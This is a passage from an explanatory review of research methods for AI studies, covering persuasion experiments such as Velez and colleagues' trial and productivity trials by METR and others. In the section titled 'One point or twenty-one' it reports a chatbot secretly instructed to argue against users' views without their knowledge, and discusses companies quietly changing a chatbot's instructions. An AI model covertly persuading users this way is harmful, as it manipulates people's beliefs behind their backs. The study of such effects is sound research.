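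In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. A 2025 follow-up by Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations worked even when people perceived the AI as human, so their effect doesn't depend on people knowing that it is a machine and trusting it to have no stake in the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues credit the 2024 work with identifying information as an effective means of persuasion, which fits their own results.

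These findings suggest that beliefs about the source explain little of AI's lead over human persuaders. A balanced placebo design could test this directly by separately varying who writes the messages and whom participants think they are talking to. It would have to use the slowed AI, since participants would not believe that a person could type 294 words in a second.

### Delay, money and disguised surveys

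Measuring opinions later rules out effects that last only as long as the session, such as a good mood or politeness towards a helpful partner. About a third of the effect in the US election experiment remained a month later. In the *Levers* experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o lasted a month.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer, a median of ten months, and got answers from 2,782 of about 4,055 people. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, a difference that could be due to chance. They argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to attribute to people saying what researchers want to hear. This is convincing for the 1.9 points, but the 11 points that disappeared could have been either real persuasion that people forgot or answers given to please the researchers.

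Another check is to have the AI try to persuade people in both directions. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to strengthen people's views, weaken them, or have a non-political conversation. The AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days but never more confident. People who just wanted to cooperate should have moved in whichever direction the AI pushed, unless they were already too confident to move up.

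A choice about money shows that people will do more than tick a box, but they may still be trying to please the researchers. In de Quidt and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, hints from the researchers changed how people shared money in a game. Someone offered the chance to donate after ten minutes of hearing about Save the Children knows that giving is the kind choice, and it costs her at most £1. When researchers in the Save the Children study offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

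Disguised surveys deal with demand effects most directly. Days after the conversation, participants get a questionnaire under another name, with the important question placed among others. If they don't connect it with the chatbot, they have no reason to give answers that please the chatbot's makers. The disguise can't work right after the chat, so this method always measures a delayed effect. It also deceives participants, so researchers should tell them afterwards. Some participants will not answer the second survey.

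Combining the methods is better than choosing one. A shift in opinion on a disguised survey a month later would be strong evidence of real persuasion. If there was no shift by then, the conversation might still have had a real effect on the day, which matters if it is held the night before an election.

### One point or twenty-one

Velez and colleagues tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. In the covert group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally, in a sentence or two and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the same chatbot without those instructions, and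 one of them also had an openly persuasive conversation inside a survey at the end.

| | Covert persuasion | Open persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Everyone who used the ordinary chatbot, before the survey chat | The control group, after its chat about autumn |
| When measured | After eight weeks | Immediately after the conversation |
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
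| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The figures of 1 and 21 points come from an analysis the researchers added later, which counted neutral answers as opposition. By the main measure, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of covert persuasion. The comparison group for covert persuasion was barely contaminated, because only about 1% of people in it heard the ordinary chatbot argue the relevant side.

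**Dose.** Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the chatbot mention a basic income, even though the researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week and added economic news to prompt the subject. Assignment raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so correcting for compliance, as described earlier, doubles the effect to 0.068 standard deviations, which closes only about a tenth of the gap.

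Participants who did hear the argument heard little of it. The chatbot's sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Velez and colleagues found no larger effect among people whose earlier conversations predicted more exposure, but the test had little power to detect one, because the most exposed third had only about one more persuasive conversation than the least exposed third. At the average effect per conversation, that would add about 0.03 standard deviations, well within the difference's margin of error of roughly 0.09.

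**Time to measurement.** Some people in the covert group last heard the argument weeks before the final survey. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening for it in the previous 24 hours, the corrected effect was 0.14 standard deviations. People weren't randomly assigned to that group, but the figure suggests recency matters. The researchers cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. If it faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the *Levers* experiments, about 0.14 would have remained after a month.

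**Openness.** Participants easily noticed the open chatbot's purpose. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher than the autumn chatbot for trying to persuade them, whereas covert instructions raised that rating by only 0.13. But secrecy alone doesn't make persuasion fail. In a pilot, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had secret instructions either to defend it or to give a balanced account. The defence moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after about nine. The topic and the comparator were different, so the pilot gives only a rough idea of what covert persuasion can do when a conversation on the subject is guaranteed.

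**Demand effects** could have inflated the open result much more than the covert one. People in the open group answered the same three questions immediately before and after a conversation that plainly argued one side. De Quidt and colleagues' larger estimates, which came from a similar design, are big enough that demand could in principle explain the whole 0.36. That is unlikely, because the effects of similar conversations have lasted for months in other studies and a chatbot's arguments are a less direct hint. But nothing in this experiment shows how large the demand effect was.

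The small dose and the long wait probably explain most of the gap, with demand effects adding an unknown amount to the larger figure. The smaller figure is the better estimate of what a company could achieve by quietly changing a chatbot's instructions on one subject. Even that estimate may be too high, because the researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, although a company could also instruct its chatbot to push harder. The larger figure is relevant to a campaign that can get voters to talk to a chatbot, and it should be multiplied by the share who would. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

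To separate the explanations, researchers could have everyone discuss basic income with a chatbot for ten minutes, and randomly assign each person's chatbot to argue openly, argue covertly or stay balanced. A random half of each group would answer questions straight away, and the other half a week later in a disguised survey. The open and covert groups would get about the same dose, and researchers could estimate the effects of openness and delay separately.

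## Controls in productivity studies

Productivity researchers can time people's work, but many ask workers how much time AI saves them instead. METR did both in a 2025 trial with experienced programmers. The programmers estimated that AI had made them faster, but they took longer on tasks where they were allowed to use it.

### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

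Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI but could still use search engines, even though some use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and recorded their own time.

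METR randomised tasks instead of people, so each developer served as their own control. If it had split the 16 developers into two groups of eight, it could have reliably detected only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. The drawback, as in the study of biology questions, is that what people learn from AI can carry over to tasks they do without it.

The last column of the table applies each percentage to a task that would take an hour without AI.

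| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time | A 60-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% more) | 71 minutes |

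### What the developers believed

After many hours of using AI, the developers had barely lowered their estimate of how much time it saved, but the AI group in the Active Site biology trial became less optimistic as the trial went on. A dead cell culture is hard to overlook, but a programmer who finishes a task in 71 minutes with AI doesn't find out that it would have taken 60 without it.

METR didn't vary what developers believed, so the gap between their beliefs and the measured result doesn't show that expectations affected their performance. High hopes may have made them work faster with AI, in which case the tools themselves slowed them by more than 19%. But strong belief in AI wasn't enough to produce a net gain in this trial.

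Developers' belief that AI was helping may have caused part of the slowdown by leading them to overuse it. They were free to ignore AI, so anyone who noticed that it was wasting their time could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among five factors that probably contributed. Researchers usually worry about the opposite effect, in which expectations make a treatment look better than it is.

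Developers might also have misjudged how long tasks took for reasons unrelated to their earlier beliefs. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and a task that feels easier may also seem shorter.

### Objections to the slowdown

The developers may have been slower because they were still learning to use Cursor, which only 44% had used before. However, those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. With so few developers, these comparisons could miss a moderate learning effect, and they can't rule out gains that take months of practice.

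Developers couldn't save easy tasks for one condition, because they submitted their tasks before random assignment. By chance, the tasks assigned to AI were slightly harder. They took 34% longer on average than the tasks without AI, and adjusting for the developers' time forecasts reduced the difference to 19%. The adjustment is valid because the developers made their forecasts before assignment.

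The choice of tasks limits where the result applies. METR asked for tasks of no more than two hours, and one developer said the tasks came "from the small end" of normal work. There was also some evidence that the slowdown was larger on tasks developers knew well, so AI may have been more useful to people working on unfamiliar code.

Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. A fair coin would produce an imbalance this large about one time in ten, but developers might also have abandoned tasks when they couldn't use AI. If they abandoned the slowest ones, working without AI would look faster than it was. Becker and colleagues reply that the slowdown was similar among developers who had not accidentally dropped any tasks, and that the tasks developers dropped on purpose did not seem unusual.

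Differences in effort are harder to rule out. A developer might concentrate harder without AI to prove they can manage, or relax when AI is doing some of the work. The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and found that developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time when they could use AI. But they also spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, which is time that using the tool requires.

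Developers may also have done more on each task with AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, though more code isn't necessarily better. But those who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others, and they should have slowed down more if the extra work explained the slowdown.

Developers timed themselves, but this probably doesn't explain the slowdown. They thought AI was saving them time, so wishful recording should have made the AI tasks look shorter. Other outcome measures showed a similar slowdown. Contamination was rare, with three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings.

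The slowdown therefore seems real for these developers and these tools, but it may not hold for others. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an outside reanalysis, allowed for differences between this trial and other possible trials of the same question. It estimated a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed developers down on average. These figures depend heavily on assumptions borrowed from medicine and economics, because the variation between such trials can't be estimated from only one.

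### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and lower pay of $50 an hour. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks from 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI allowed, the original developers took 18% less time (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new ones took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

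METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers kept themselves or certain tasks out of the study. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

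Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 60 minutes without AI. With AI, 70 of them would take 57 minutes each and the other 30 would take 20.

| Tasks submitted | Average time with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 45.9 minutes | 24% |
| All but 15 of those best suited to AI | 50.5 minutes | 16% |
| Only the 70 ordinary ones | 57 minutes | 5% |

Each row is a fair comparison for the tasks the developer submitted, because the developer chose them before random assignment. Only the first row describes the developer's work as a whole. If the developers who gain most from AI refuse to join the study, their absence biases the estimate in the same way.

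Dropping tasks after the toss is worse because it makes the comparison unfair even for the submitted tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers also struggled to record their time when they did other work while waiting for an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself. Counting the time spent on other work would make AI look slower than it was.

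METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound, and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Most known problems lower the estimate. But the difference between the two trials' results doesn't measure AI's progress, because the pay, the tasks and most of the developers also changed.

### Can a control group still go without AI?

One of METR's developers compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Like the internet-only participants discussed earlier, people who agree to work without AI may be out of practice, which would exaggerate AI's benefit. Refusals bias the result in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

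METR has considered several alternatives. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept a no-AI condition. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would give developers less scope to pick their tasks, but even more of them would refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. Giving everyone the same task would remove that choice, though the result may not apply to other work.

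*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating how long tasks would take without AI and measuring only how long they take with it. If an expert estimates that a basic JavaScript interpreter would take 80 hours to write without AI, but it would actually take 40, the calculated speed-up will be twice the true one. This error cancels out when researchers compare two AI models on the same tasks, because both calculations use the same estimate. The method is therefore much better for tracking progress from one model to the next than for measuring AI's total effect.

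A no-AI group remains practical when the task is short and participants don't depend on AI for it. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a workplace-style business problem, with or without an AI assistant, and paid them according to performance. AI helped people at every level of education, especially the less educated. Everyone then did a second exercise without AI, which let the researchers check whether the benefit lasted.

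### METR's comparison of two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had AI. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time for the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing AI model. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

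With this design, participants don't have to give up AI and can't hold back the tasks best suited to it, and a computer can measure how fast the script runs. Counting only active human time also avoids having to decide what to record while an agent works. But it leaves out computing costs and waiting time, so a model that saves an hour of human attention by running all night would look better than it might to an employer who needs the result quickly.

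A speed-up calculated this way can also make a small improvement look large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Opus 4.6 group had cut the script's running time from 100 minutes to 41 after 4.4 hours, and to 40 after eight. If the Fable 5 group got to 40 minutes after 4.4 hours, it would be 1.8 times as fast, but its script would run only one minute faster than the other group's at that point. Researchers should therefore report both groups' results throughout the eight hours.

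As an active placebo, the older model controls for the effects of having any AI, such as extra confidence. It controls for Fable 5's reputation only if participants don't know which model they have. Participants who know they have the newer model may delegate more to it, while those who know they have the older one may check its work more carefully or become discouraged.

The comparison also can't measure AI's total effect, because the pilot's 1.8-fold speedup is relative to Opus 4.6 rather than to working without AI. If Opus 4.6 makes people three times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them 5.4 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 doesn't help, Fable 5 makes them 1.8 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 makes tasks take 19% longer, as the early-2025 tools did in METR's first trial, Fable 5 makes them 1.5 times as fast.

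### When Fable 5 disappeared

An export control order made Fable 5 unavailable to all customers from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the interruption as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes who has the treatment. Hua compared the change in merge rate among Fable 5 users with the change among developers who had never used it. The merge rate is the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that developers accept.

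Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) compares 297 affected developers with 8,908 controls. It estimates that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points (confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Most of the affected developers had switched to Opus 4.8.

This is consistent with METR's pilot. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the gap between the models was probably smaller. Developers could also have finished work sooner with Fable 5 without getting a larger share of it merged. Many everyday tasks may also be easy enough for either model.

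Nobody could opt out of the interruption, which avoids one of METR's problems. But developers could still postpone their hardest tasks until Fable 5 returned, and a task that nobody attempts doesn't lower the merge rate.

### Trials in workplaces

In the first trials of generative AI at work, researchers could easily withhold it from the control group. In a 2023 coding experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues, developers with an AI assistant built a very basic web server 56% faster than those without one. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang also found a substantial gain in a professional writing experiment published the same year. Becker and colleagues point out that the web server was unlike most software work and probably resembled examples in the AI's training data.

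Later researchers studied people doing their own jobs. In three field experiments reported in 2025, Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that an AI assistant increased developers' pull requests by 26%. The assistant was less capable than GPT-4, so the result isn't a good guide to current tools.

In early 2026, Microsoft made two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, available to its engineers. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The gain lasted all four months of the study, so first-week excitement can't explain all of it. Microsoft's engineers had already had other AI coding tools for years, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from those tools.

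Microsoft didn't assign the agents at random. An engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI were more than three times as high if over a quarter of the people under the same senior manager used it as if none did. Adopters may therefore have belonged to unusually energetic teams, which could account for part of the 24%.

An employer can avoid this problem by introducing a tool to teams in random order. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested such phased roll-outs, in which the teams still waiting serve as the control group. Everyone gets the tool eventually, so fewer people should object. But a waiting team may save up tasks that suit AI, as developers in METR's study did. It would then get less done while waiting and more once the tool arrived, which would exaggerate the tool's benefit.

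If everyone already has access, the employer can randomly choose some workers to receive training or reminders to use AI. If this encouragement raises AI use from 70% to 90% and output by 2%, correcting for compliance, as described earlier, gives an effect of 2% / 0.20, or 10%. The correction also multiplies the sampling error by five, so the trial needs 25 times as many workers as one in which everybody follows their assignment. The result applies only to workers who use AI only when encouraged, and AI may help these workers least.

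*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, estimated the effects of both having access to AI and using it. AI made service faster and raised customers' ratings, but it didn't reduce how often customers had to try again. An employer who looked only at ratings would have concluded that AI solved more problems.

### Workers who know they are in a trial

People may work harder because someone is watching, which is often called the Hawthorne effect. This effect cancels out if it is equal in both groups, but not if researchers visit only the AI group to ask how the new tool is working.

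Employees also have a stake in the result. Control workers who suspect that the trial will decide whether an AI tool replaces them have a reason to outperform the tool. This is sometimes called the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. Control workers may instead become discouraged, especially if they sit beside colleagues who have the tool and their manager judges everyone by the same targets. Workers who want to keep the tool have a reason to make it look good.

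Routine records from before the trial, and from similar teams outside it, can help detect these reactions. Suppose all teams used to finish 10 tasks a week. During the trial, the AI teams finish 12, the control teams 11 and the outside teams still 10. The estimated effect of AI is one task a week, but the control teams have evidently changed. The true effect is two tasks if only the control teams are trying harder, and one if the AI teams have increased their effort by the same amount. The records can reveal the problem but can't establish which figure is right.

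Several developers in METR's study said that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive, even though they weren't competing with a rival group.

### What to measure

| Measure | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' estimates of time saved | Learning how people feel about a tool | Requires them to imagine working without it |
| Time that workers record for each task | Work that happens away from a computer | Mistakes, and confusion when several tasks overlap |
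| Time from logs or screen recordings | Checking workers' records | May count waiting as work, and misses thinking away from the screen |
| Counts of finished work | Large studies over many months | People may split work into smaller pieces or do it less well |
| Quality scores from blinded graders | Detecting speed gained by careless work | Graders may miss faults that appear later, or recognise AI's style |

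Workers' own estimates are the cheapest evidence to collect and the least trustworthy. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt that the gain was this large. The developers in its 2025 trial had been wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

Logs avoid the reliance on impressions, but researchers still have to determine what the AI replaced. METR's Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of the organisation's staff using Claude Code to see whether such transcripts could give an upper limit on the time saved. A transcript can show that AI did a job that would take a person ten hours, but not whether anyone would have done that job by hand.

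For this reason, METR distinguishes gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in value. For example, suppose a programmer used to spend eight hours a day fixing bugs. AI doesn't speed up the fixes but makes prototypes ten times faster to build, so she now spends half the day on each. She has gained nothing on her old tasks. Her new day's work would have taken 44 hours without AI, 5.5 times as long as it takes her now. If four hours of prototyping with AI is worth as much to her employer as six hours of fixing bugs, the value of her day has risen by a factor of only 1.25.

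Counts of finished work can also hide burdens on other people. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that analyses software teams. Individual developers' gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than those gains.

Measuring speed and quality separately can leave a trial without a clear answer if AI improves one and harms the other. A better measure is the time each piece of work takes to meet a quality standard set in advance, including corrections and other people's reviewing. METR's 2025 trial came close to this, because developers counted the time they spent on changes that reviewers requested. The measure excluded the reviewers' own time, which someone deciding whether to buy AI for a whole team would need to include.
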